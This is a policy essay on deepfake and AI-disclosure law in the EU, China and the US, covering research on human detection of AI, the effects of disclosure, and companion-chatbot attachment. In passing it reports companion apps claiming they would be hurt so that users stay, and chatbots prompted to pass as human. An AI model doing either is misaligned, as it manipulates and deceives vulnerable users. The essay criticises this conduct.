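Article 3(60) of the EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as an image, audio or video that AI has generated or altered, that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and that gives someone the false impression that it is genuine or true (quoted from Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines divide this definition into four criteria, and content must meet all four to count as a deepfake.

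The first is that the content must closely resemble its subject, judged by distinctive features such as a face or a way of speaking, but it need not be identical.

The second is that the subject must be "existing." The Commission reads this to include anything that could plausibly exist or have existed, so a deepfake doesn't need a real original. A realistic video of an invented influencer testing a real product can therefore count, while a picture of elephants driving cars cannot. This is a broad reading, and a court could reject it. If it stands, the EU's labeling duty will cover much more than imitations of particular people.

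The third criterion is what the content depicts. "Entities" means animals and other living things, and "objects" includes buildings, artworks and consumer goods, so an advertisement can be a deepfake if AI makes the product look better than it is. An advertisement that shows a real car in front of AI-generated scenery usually isn't one, as long as it doesn't mislead people about the car.

The last criterion, false appearance, takes the most judgment. It depends on how the content would strike its likely audience in the setting where they see it, not on whether anyone meant to deceive. Filmgoers don't expect the prairie behind the actors to be real, so an AI-generated prairie doesn't make the film a deepfake, but a digitally de-aged or entirely AI-generated actor probably does.

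For chatbots, the Commission considers an average member of the audience, but for a deepfake, it may be enough that children, elderly people or others who know little about AI are likely to see it and would be fooled. The person publishing it doesn't have to anticipate every later repost, so a video made for a subscribers-only page doesn't have to be judged as though everyone online will see it.

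### The visible label and the personal-use exclusion

Article 50(4) places the labeling duty on the deployer, the person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. An advertising agency that makes a deepfake of a celebrity is a deployer. A client that commissions the advertisement but leaves the use of AI to the agency is not a deployer, and neither is a platform that only shows the advertisement.

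People must be able to see or hear the label without a tool, at the latest when they first encounter the content. A video usually needs a notice at the start, and more later if viewers are likely to join partway through. For films, satire and other evidently creative works, the deployer need only disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary label applies. Article 50(4) also requires a label on AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

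The AI Act exempts people who use AI in a "purely personal non-professional activity" from the duties of deployers. The European Commission's example is individuals who make deepfakes in their personal capacity and spread them on social media. Suppose a man who earns nothing from his posts makes a convincing video of his mayor accepting a bribe. Article 50(4) would not require him to label it, even if a million people watched it. A newspaper that made the same video would have to label it, and so would someone who regularly makes money from posting, because the Commission counts that as professional.

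The exclusion sensibly means that families don't have to label their Christmas cards. But it depends on who made the deepfake, regardless of how many people see it, which fits poorly with a duty meant to reduce deception and misinformation. The mayor could still use other laws, such as those on defamation or data protection, and the company whose tool made the video must still mark it.

### Hidden marks

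Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate or alter images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognize it as AI-made. Providers must also offer people who come across the content a way to detect the mark.

Providers can mark or identify AI-generated content in several ways. A watermark is a faint pattern in the pixels or sound. Metadata is information stored in the file alongside the content, so it is easy to add but also easy to lose. A provider can also keep a log or digital fingerprint of what its system has produced and compare suspicious files with it later. For privacy reasons, the Commission says marks should not be used to process information about who created the content, so a mark can show that something is fake without identifying the person who made it.

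The Act requires these methods to be effective, reliable, interoperable and robust. A robust method still works after common alterations and deliberate attacks. But providers only have to meet these requirements as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the generally accepted state of the art. The guidelines set no minimum share of marks that must survive. A voluntary code of practice generally calls for several layers of marking at once, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Companies that don't sign the code have to show regulators that their own methods are adequate.

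Routine edits, such as correcting grammar or removing red-eye from a photograph, are exempt from marking, but replacing a face or changing the shape of someone's body is not. The marking duty doesn't cover source code or very short outputs, such as single words.

Article 50 has applied since August, but providers of generative systems already on the market by then had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. Regulators have therefore been able to enforce the marking duty against most existing products for only a few days. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the original proposal would have given those providers until February 2, 2027.

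Article 50 also leaves a gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It applies to finished AI systems, including those with an open-source license, but the Commission only encourages companies that release models or other components to build in marking. A hobbyist who assembles a private image generator from downloaded parts could make an unlabeled, unmarked deepfake, and arguably nobody would have breached Article 50.

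### China's broader labeling duty

China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 1, 2025. Its measures cover more of the people who handle AI content than the EU's do. Companies that offer generative AI must label content that could confuse or mislead the public, and must put identifying metadata in the files. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata and warn viewers if they find it, if the user declares the content AI-generated, or if they detect other signs of AI generation. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove, alter or forge the marks.

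In China, the man with the video of his mayor would therefore have to declare it. If he lied, the platform would still have to look for the hidden mark. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks, but the AI Act doesn't require it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks. That law lists prominent marking of deceptive images, audio and video, whether or not AI produced them, as one possible way to reduce those risks.

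### Rules against deception

The United States has no general federal requirement to label deepfakes. Two federal agencies have instead relied on older powers to deal with fraud and unwanted calls.

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received robocalls in which a clone of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. In February, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers therefore need consent from the people they call before using one, with some exceptions, such as emergencies.

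The FCC's ruling covers any artificial voice, including one that resembles nobody as well as a clone of the president's, so the FCC does not have to prove whom the caller was imitating. The ruling requires consent to the call, but it gives a person who has agreed to hear from a company's automated system no general right to be told that the voice is AI.

A rule from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection, took effect in April 2024 and forbids anyone to falsely pose as a business or government body in commerce, or to misrepresent an affiliation with one. The FTC can seek refunds for victims and civil penalties. The rule applies whatever technology is used, so nobody has to decide whether a voice was realistic enough to count as a deepfake, and a criminal who hires an actor to play a bank employee breaks the rule just as one who uses a voice clone does.

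The rule as adopted doesn't cover impersonation of private individuals, such as when a caller uses a cloned voice to pose as someone's grandson in jail. Fraud laws still apply to that caller. In February 2024 the FTC proposed to extend the rule to individuals and asked whether companies that supply the tools should be liable. Impersonation scams cost Americans billions of dollars a year.

### Intimate images

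Labels are least useful for sexual deepfakes, because the person depicted suffers even if every viewer knows the image is fake. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries," which are images made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, and the law exempts matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

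The criminal offense therefore still depends partly on how the image looks. A crude fake may not meet the definition, even though it can still humiliate someone. It is also debatable whether a large "AI-generated" label would take a realistic image outside the definition, since the test applies to the image as a whole.

The same Act has required platforms since May 2026 to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, note that EU law sets no such fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) and concluded that deepfake pornography affected 50 MEPs, including about one in six of the women. That figure includes members whose names appeared in search results where the content may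 have been deleted or never existed. They found sites actively hosting manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages that showed a biography or portrait next to a link to a "nudifier," an app that undresses people in photographs.

The EU now bans nudification tools. It had previously treated nudification mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency, Euronews (2026) reports. Since December 2, 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments to the AI Act, has banned systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

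According to the operative text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaks the law by offering a system that can produce prohibited material only if one of two conditions is met. The first is that the system is intended to make that material. The second is that the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training or abilities, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

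An app that its maker advertises for undressing strangers is illegal because of its purpose. A general image generator that undresses people whenever a user asks is illegal if its provider has no adequate filters. An occasional prohibited image doesn't make the generator illegal if the provider has good filters and fixes the failures it learns about. Someone who uses a system professionally breaks the law only if they use it for the prohibited purpose, so an accidental image is not a violation.

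Ability matters in the second situation, since a provider whose system cannot make nude images has nothing to prevent. But according to the recitals, the explanatory part of the regulation, the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. The ban therefore depends on both what a system can do and what its provider has done about it. It is also stricter than the labeling rules, because the image has to depict the person realistically but does not have to fool anyone.

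The AI Act's exclusion for personal use seems to apply here too, so a teenager who used an AI tool at home to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude would not break the Act. The company that supplied the tool would, and the teenager might still face criminal charges under national law.

Enforcement has started slowly. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the day the ban took effect. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down. One day is too short to judge the ban, but the sites' operators had known about it for months.

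Their main safeguard seems to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm they have consent. That is probably inadequate for a system built to make intimate images, because the recitals call for reliable ways to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, and a checkbox records only the uploader's claim. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated picture to avoid using a real person. None rejected it on content grounds, eight began to undress the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. This suggests the sites check very little, although their operators could reply that the test involved no real person who could have refused.

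The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission has also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading through their app stores, search engine and social networks. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until January 8, 2027.

### Rights in a voice or face

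Likeness laws give the person imitated a legal claim of their own, even if the imitation is neither sexual nor fraudulent. Tennessee, home to much of the American music industry, passed the first prominent one aimed at AI, the ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024. The act adds voice to the state's existing protection for names and likenesses. It covers simulations of a voice as well as recordings, if people can readily identify whose voice it is.

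Someone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized imitation can be liable. So can someone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to make unauthorized imitations, which resembles the first half of the EU's nudification ban. A general audio program that is good at cloning voices should not create liability, since cloning particular people without permission isn't its main purpose. The Act has no equivalent of the second half of the EU ban, so it doesn't require the program's maker to add safeguards.

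The NO FAKES bill, which its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over highly realistic digital replicas of their voice or appearance. Platforms would have to remove unauthorized replicas after receiving a notice. The bill includes exceptions for news, documentaries and parody. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

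Denmark's government proposed a similar protection through copyright law in the summer of 2025. It would let people object when others share realistic digital imitations of their face, voice or other personal characteristics without consent. The protection would last until 50 years after a person's death, with exceptions for satire and parody. Under the draft, the law was to take effect on March 31, 2026.

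In all three, a label is not a defense by itself. A perfect clone of a singer's voice on an album marked "AI-generated" deceives nobody, but it may still compete with the singer's own records. The right can also restrict speech that misleads no one, so the exceptions matter a great deal. In 2025, a federal judge struck down one of California's election deepfake laws on free-speech grounds.

### Labels and dishonest users

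Critics often say that labeling laws affect only people who are willing to comply, since someone who fakes a video to ruin a mayor's career won't label it as fake. This is largely true of Article 50(4), which relies on the person who makes the deepfake to label it and exempts private individuals. The visible label is useful mainly for content from advertisers, broadcasters and other businesses that can be fined and have a reputation to protect.

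Marking by providers doesn't depend on the user's honesty. If someone makes a fake with an ordinary commercial video generator, the company adds the hidden mark automatically. A platform that checks for marks can then warn viewers, who often can't spot a good fake. How much this helps depends on whether the mark is still there when the video reaches them.

Platforms often don't show viewers the metadata about a file's origin. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight large platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, a widely used industry standard for such metadata. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and only if they opened the description. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger test that year with about 500 AI-generated posts on several platforms, which labeled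 only about 30%. Both tests came before the EU's marking duty, so platforms may have improved since. But the failures happened largely after the files left the AI companies, at a stage that Article 50(2) doesn't regulate.

Watermarks generally survive reposting better, because compressing or cropping a picture doesn't always erase a pattern in its pixels. They are weaker against deliberate attack. In a 2024 competition held with NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 95% of the invisible watermarks from a set of images with little visible damage. Doing so took expertise, but once an expert has built a removal tool, anyone can use it.

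Marks will catch careless fakers more often than determined ones, who can remove the mark or use an open-weight model that never adds one. An unmarked video may therefore still be fake, but people may come to treat a missing mark as proof that a video is real.

Platforms' duties don't depend on the faker's honesty either. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires a platform to remove an intimate image whether or not the person who posted it admits that it is fake. But somebody first has to find the image and report it. Shultz and colleagues argue that EU law likewise acts only after the harm is done and leaves victims to search for the images. Its strongest duties also fall on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites, often offshore.

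They would put more pressure on the businesses these sites need, including app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars. Mantzarlis found that the nudifier sites still relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and that at least two sent users' photos to a model they labeled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Regulators can fine or negotiate with Google much more easily than with an anonymous site operator. They have less leverage over copies of an open-weight model, because a site that has downloaded one no longer needs the company that made it.

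## Does it matter whether people know they are dealing with a machine?

Disclosure laws rest on the idea that people should know when they are dealing with a machine. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman went further and argued that a machine's resemblance to a person is itself a good reason to regulate it. They worried about different consequences, and a notice that says "this is an AI" would address some much better than others.

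### Red flags, counterfeit people and seeming consciousness

In *Turing's Red Flag*, Walsh (2015) modeled his proposal on a British law of 1865 that required someone with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. He thought that law was too strict and noted that the railways profited from it, but he agreed that people should be warned about a new technology until society has adjusted to it. His "Turing Red Flag law" would require designers to make autonomous systems unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the systems to identify themselves at the start of every interaction, even with another AI.

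Walsh feared that an AI might impersonate someone people trust and manipulate them, or that people might fall in love with one. He also feared accidents if people assumed that a machine had human abilities it lacked. Many of his examples are self-driving cars, which don't seem human in the way a chatbot does. A driver following one in fog might like to know that it has radar and is unlikely to brake suddenly. In that case the label is useful because it gives people information about what the machine can do. Walsh accepted that his law would have drawbacks, since a robot that passes for human might make a better companion for an elderly person. He thought society might repeal the law once AI became normal.

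Dennett's proposal was harsher. In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, which Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes at length, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to treat them much as it treats counterfeit money, making it illegal to create them or pass them along. AI companies would build in a watermark like the pattern that protects most banknotes. Phones and computers would warn users when they detected it, and anyone who disabled the watermark would face "horrific penalties."

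His main concern was that counterfeit people would do enormous damage to human trust, even if people could learn to expose them for a while. Democracy depends on the informed consent of voters, and he thought counterfeit people would either talk voters into things or drive them to stop paying attention.

Some philosophers who discussed the essay on Daily Nous thought it conflicted with Dennett's own earlier view. He had long argued that a system has beliefs to the extent that treating it as having them helps to predict what it does, which seems to leave little room for calling a good chatbot a fake. Others replied that Dennett never equated having beliefs with being a person, and that a machine can be credited with beliefs and still be forbidden to pose as human. The reply seems right, and it is convenient for legislators, who can ban posing as human without deciding what goes on inside the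 machine. Three years after the essay, Marcus, in *We URGENTLY need a federal law forbidding AI from impersonating humans*, urged Congress to pass the kind of law Dennett wanted.

Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is concerned about people who know they are talking to an AI. *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025) describes a system with fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long memory, apparent goals and a habit of talking about its experiences. He thinks companies could build one within a few years using mostly existing techniques. He believes it would not be conscious, but that many users would think it was, and some would campaign for its rights and even citizenship. He wants companies to build AI that "only ever presents itself as an AI" and never claims to suffer or to have feelings. He also wants designers to build in moments that break the illusion,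 perhaps as a legal requirement.

Suleyman says AI that seems conscious will appear only if someone deliberately engineers it. Francesca Rossi, an AI ethics specialist quoted in IBM's *How to stop AI from seeming conscious*, is less sure, because developers add language, memory and empathy for ordinary practical reasons and the illusion can emerge when these features are combined. If she is right, a law that depended on the developer's intent would miss much of what Suleyman fears. People who think an AI might really be conscious object instead that a system trained never to mention feelings could not report them if it had any. Suleyman answers that there is no evidence of consciousness in current systems and that discussing their welfare is premature and dangerous.

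Between them, these writers make three claims. The first is the moral claim that deceiving people about whether they are dealing with a human wrongs them, even if nothing else bad happens. The second is that machines that pass for people will erode trust in all communication, including genuine communication. The third is that people will come to rely on humanlike machines, be swayed by them or grow attached to them. The first two claims assume that people often can't tell whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and researchers have tested that assumption directly.

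### Can people tell?

People often can't tell a machine from a human in text conversations. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, released a study that used the three-party version of Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge chats with a human and a machine at the same time and then says which is the human. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 126 students and 158 people recruited online took part, and that each conversation lasted five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

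The two newer models did this well only when the researchers told them to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without that instruction, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and LLaMa to 38%. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but are less able to work out how to do so. This matters for the law because whoever writes a chatbot's instructions has a good deal of control over whether people mistake it for a person.

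Longer conversations didn't help the judges much. The version published in 2026 added a replication with 205 new participants and 15-minute chats, in which judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and LLaMa 56%. Judges also struggled in Finnish, a smaller language. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) expected Finns to spot a model when the conversation drew on their language and culture, but after 36 games the judges had been right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Thirty-six games is a small sample, and all of these models are old by now. The judges also knew that one of their two partners was a machine, which people don't usually know when a stranger messages them.

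Imitating a particular person is harder. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of them, using ten years of that person's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues each chatted with both the real person and the imitation, and 13 correctly identified the real person. Guessing could easily produce that result, but so could an ability to tell about two times out of three, so the experiment is weak evidence either way. In ten other rounds, the system competed against the person's friends to imitate that person, and it won seven.

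People recognized machines much more often in spoken conversation, at least until the autumn of 2025. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and asked 397 participants to judge the recordings. Across 2,968 judgments, the best system passed for human 31% of the time and the worst 7%. Listeners recognized real English conversations as human 87% of the time. The systems' replies made sense and took account of what the speaker had said earlier, but their speech was too regular in rhythm and rarely included hesitations or audible breaths. Companies can work on those faults, and data collection ended in September 2025, so newer systems may well do better.

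A cloned voice reading a prepared line is more convincing. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a cheap commercial service. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made that mistake with two different people whose voices were similar. Another 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, where guessing would give 50%.

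The identity result is more worrying for fraud. An employee who gets a call that seems to be from her boss is listening to what the boss wants and hasn't been asked to check for signs of AI. The clips averaged only about five seconds, but a longer call wouldn't necessarily help her. As clips got longer, listeners asked to spot AI did better, but those asked to judge identity became more likely to say that both voices belonged to the same person.

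Later research hasn't found an easy remedy. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* that people did better than chance with both faces and voices, but skill at one didn't carry over to the other. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices. Telling people to be more careful is therefore a poor substitute for telling them when they are dealing with a machine.

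### The right to know

Suppose a widower phones a charity's bereavement line and talks for an hour with someone he takes to be a volunteer. The conversation helps him, but a week later he learns that the volunteer was a machine. He has lost no money and nobody has misused what he said. Many people would still say the charity wronged him, because he had agreed to confide in a person, not a machine.

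No experiment can prove or refute that judgment. The detection studies show only that the situation can easily arise and that the widower couldn't be expected to protect himself. Someone who cares only about results might answer that the charity should say nothing if honesty would make the call less comforting. Yidan Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard once they learned a reply came from an AI. Exercising the right to know could therefore leave the widower less comforted, though he seems better placed than the charity to decide whether knowing is worth that loss.

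A notice at the start of the call would meet most of this complaint, and perhaps all of it, depending on what else the machine says about itself. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts machines by what they claim to be.

| Level | What the system claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing humanlike | A delivery robot that doesn't speak |
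| 1 | A humanlike look or manner, while saying that it is a machine | An assistant that says it is "just a robot" |
| 2 | Intentions of its own, without correcting users who believe in them | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" |
| 3 | Feelings, desires or a lasting self | A chatbot that says it will miss the user |

They would make level 1 the standard for most products and allow level 3 only in rare emergencies, such as talking someone out of suicide. They count even level 1 as deception, which stretches the word, since a robot with a friendly face seems to deceive no one if it plainly says what it is. But at level 3, a chatbot might say that it is an AI and then say that it was lonely all day. If it wasn't lonely, the user may come away with a false belief that the notice did nothing to correct.

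So the moral claim holds up well whether or not notices change anyone's behavior. It supports a clear notice wherever people could be mistaken, as well as a ban on chatbots making false claims about their own feelings. It gives much less support to repeating the notice every few hours to someone who has already understood it.

### Trust in real voices

Dennett's prediction about trust is harder to test because it concerns a whole society over many years. The most direct evidence comes from an online game in which people listen to a clip and say whether it is real or fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) compares 35,532 judgments from 1,768 players with a 2021 study that used the same game. Accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but players called real recordings fake more often, and accuracy on those fell from 72.7% to 64.1%.

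Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious without getting worse at hearing the signs of a fake. Their figures also suggest that the fakes have become harder to recognize. More suspicious listeners call more clips fake, so growing suspicion alone should have raised the share of fakes they caught, but that share didn't rise. Speech from commercial services, which a fraudster could easily buy, was the hardest to spot, and listeners identified it correctly 61.3% of the time.

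The comparison has limits. The players chose to take part in a game about fakes, and about half of the clips were fake, so they had more reason to be suspicious than people do on most phone calls. Much of the real speech came from collections released after the 2021 study, and some of it may have sounded odd. A 2025 study by other researchers, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found the opposite tendency, with listeners consistently biased toward calling cloned voices human.

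Some loss of trust is also healthy. Jones thinks people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human, and his own results support this. Loss of trust does harm when people stop believing a genuine recording of a crime or a real call from a hospital.

The claim about trust is therefore plausible, and some evidence supports it for recorded speech, but Dennett's larger fears about democracy are still predictions. A disclosure law may not help much. Fraudsters will ignore it, and people may take a missing notice as proof that they are dealing with a human, just as they may take an unmarked deepfake to be real.

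### What a notice does to sales and persuasion

The best-known evidence that disclosure changes behavior comes from a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed much the same script.

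An effect that large would make disclosure one of the most powerful consumer protections available, and it explains why a company might prefer not to disclose. But the experiment is dated, because few of those customers would have had a long conversation with a machine before, whereas many people now consult one every day. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers with more experience of chatbots. A lost sale also doesn't show that the notice protected anyone, since some of those customers may have turned down an offer that would have suited them.

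Labeling written arguments as AI-generated seems to have very little effect on how persuasive they are. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had GPT-4o write arguments for four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Each of 1,601 Americans read one of the messages. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. On average, the messages moved support for the policy by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but support in that group was not significantly different from support in the group without a label. It was 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error of just under two points either way. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was,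 or whether they meant to share it.

The experiment favored the machine in some ways. The label called it an "expert," few readers had firm views on the policies, and the messages relied on evidence, which people can weigh without knowing who assembled it. Disclosure might reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness more if it made a personal appeal or claimed to have lived through something. Older participants did respond somewhat less to messages labeled as AI than to those credited to a human. The experiment also took place in July 2024, when people knew less about AI than they do now.

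The two experiments can be reconciled. Luo's customers could end the conversation early, and a notice at the start gave them a reason to. The people in the labeling experiment had agreed to read the message, and its argument persuaded them whoever had written it. This suggests that a notice protects people mainly by letting them leave, and does little for those who stay. It also suggests that the notice should come before the conversation, which is when most disclosure laws require it. The EU's labels on AI-written text about matters of public interest are unlikely to make that text much less persuasive, although they may be worth having for other reasons.

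### Attachment among people who already know

Most people who use AI companions keep using them, knowing that they are machines. This pattern is as old as chatbots. Walsh retells the story of Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked to be left alone so she could talk to ELIZA in private, although her boss had written the program.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford et al., 2025) reproduces a post from around 2022 by a user of Replika, a popular companion app. The user begins with "I know this is an AI" and then explains that "to me she's real." The user had started to worry about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it, and felt negligent for having created something that depended on them. Other users have described guilt and shame at the thought of deleting their accounts, and some companions have reportedly made this worse by saying they would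 be hurt or afraid.

In an earlier study, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and her colleagues examined 582 posts from Replika's forum on Reddit and found users who felt obliged to look after the chatbot's needs. People who post there are probably more attached than most users, so the posts show that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is a machine, but not how often this happens. In a more systematic four-week trial, reported in 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who knew they were using ChatGPT. Those who chose to spend the most time with it ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, though they may have used it more because they were lonely.

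If people become attached to a companion while knowing it is a machine, reminding them gives them no new information, but it could still work as a nudge. People who know that cigarettes are dangerous sometimes smoke less when reminded at the right moment, and Suleyman's moments of disruption rely on a similar effect. Yin and colleagues found that people feel less heard by a reply when they know AI wrote it. This is mild evidence in Suleyman's favor, though it concerns single replies, not a companion someone has had for two years.

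Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that repeated reminders could do harm. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may feel lonelier when reminded every few hours that it isn't human. Reminders may also be ineffective, since some people confide in a chatbot precisely because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip.

The evidence on both sides is indirect. The Replika posts fit the worry about harm, since they show people distressed that their companion might not last, but these users weren't reacting to a scheduled reminder. A proper test would randomly assign established companion users to different reminders, or to none, and track their mood, app use and contact with other people for several months. Until someone does that, legislators who require frequent reminders are guessing at their effect, and the isolated users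 the rule is supposed to help are most at risk if the guess is wrong.

The wording of these reminders may matter more than their frequency. California's three-hour reminder for minors says that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, while China's two-hour reminder is about time spent on the service. A message about time can interrupt a long session without telling a lonely person that their friend isn't real, so the Chinese version carries less of the risk that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo describe.

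There is good evidence that people become attached to humanlike machines, but not that a notice telling them they are dealing with a machine will prevent it, because not knowing this was never the main cause of attachment.

### Restricting what the machine does

Where a notice can't prevent the harm, the law has to deal with the conduct that causes it. A companion that tells a departing user it will be hurt, or that asks for money to keep the relationship going, puts pressure even on people who know it is a machine. New York, Washington and China already restrict some behavior of this kind, mostly to protect minors. The evidence that disclosure fails to reduce attachment is arguably the best argument for these rules, because they don't depend on whether the user was mistaken about anything.

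Such restrictions may not all work. Knox and colleagues link particular traits of AI companions to particular harms, but they say that many of these links are hypotheses for others to test. The case for restriction is strongest for plainly manipulative behavior, such as inventing distress to keep someone from leaving, because it has little legitimate use in a product. The case is next strongest for false claims to have feelings, since these also violate the right to know. Bans on memory, warmth and encouragement are much harder to justify. These traits probably contribute to attachment, but they are also a large part of what makes a tutor or an assistant useful, so banning them would give up a certain benefit for an uncertain one.

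Even the clearer cases have exceptions. Babel and colleagues' example of a permissible level 3 claim is a system telling a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die." New York's ban on suggesting that a chatbot has human emotions would appear to forbid saying this to a minor. The ban may still be a good rule, because a crisis line can bring in a human who would mean those words, but a legislature should make that choice deliberately.

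Designers also have gentler options than blunt reminders. Knox and colleagues mention Tamagotchi, the digital pets of the 1990s, which upset children by dying when neglected. Some well-kept pets instead found a partner and moved away. A companion app could likewise give users a kind way to end the relationship, or to talk less, without claiming to suffer. A law could require such an easy exit and let the designer choose the story that goes with it.

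If arguments labeled as machine-made persuade people about as well as unlabeled ones, protection has to come from rules about what the machine says and does, such as those against false advertising, fraud and undisclosed sponsorship. A chatbot that recommends a loan should perhaps have to disclose who is paying for the recommendation, which would tell the customer more than knowing it is a chatbot.

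Legislators could quickly find out which reminders leave people better off. Companies routinely show different versions of a product to different users to see which keeps them longer, and they could test reminders the same way. A statute could require the largest companion services to run such trials under outside supervision and publish the results. It could also let the regulator change the reminder's wording, so that a three-hour reminder doesn't stay in force for a decade just because it once seemed sensible.

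## How do compute thresholds work, and how well do they track capability?

A compute threshold is based on the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, which the model's users never see. Two chatbots can give the same answers in the same voice and still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Legislators chose training compute as a proxy for ability, so a threshold is useful only while the two are closely linked. The link between compute and ability has weakened since legislators set the current thresholds.

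Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and the American threshold of 10^26 is ten times as high.

### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention. Their argument starts from scaling laws. Researchers have found that a model's loss, which measures its error in predicting text, falls as developers train with more compute. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks such as programming. A model that programs well can also help an attacker, and more people will rely on it, so a failure does more damage.

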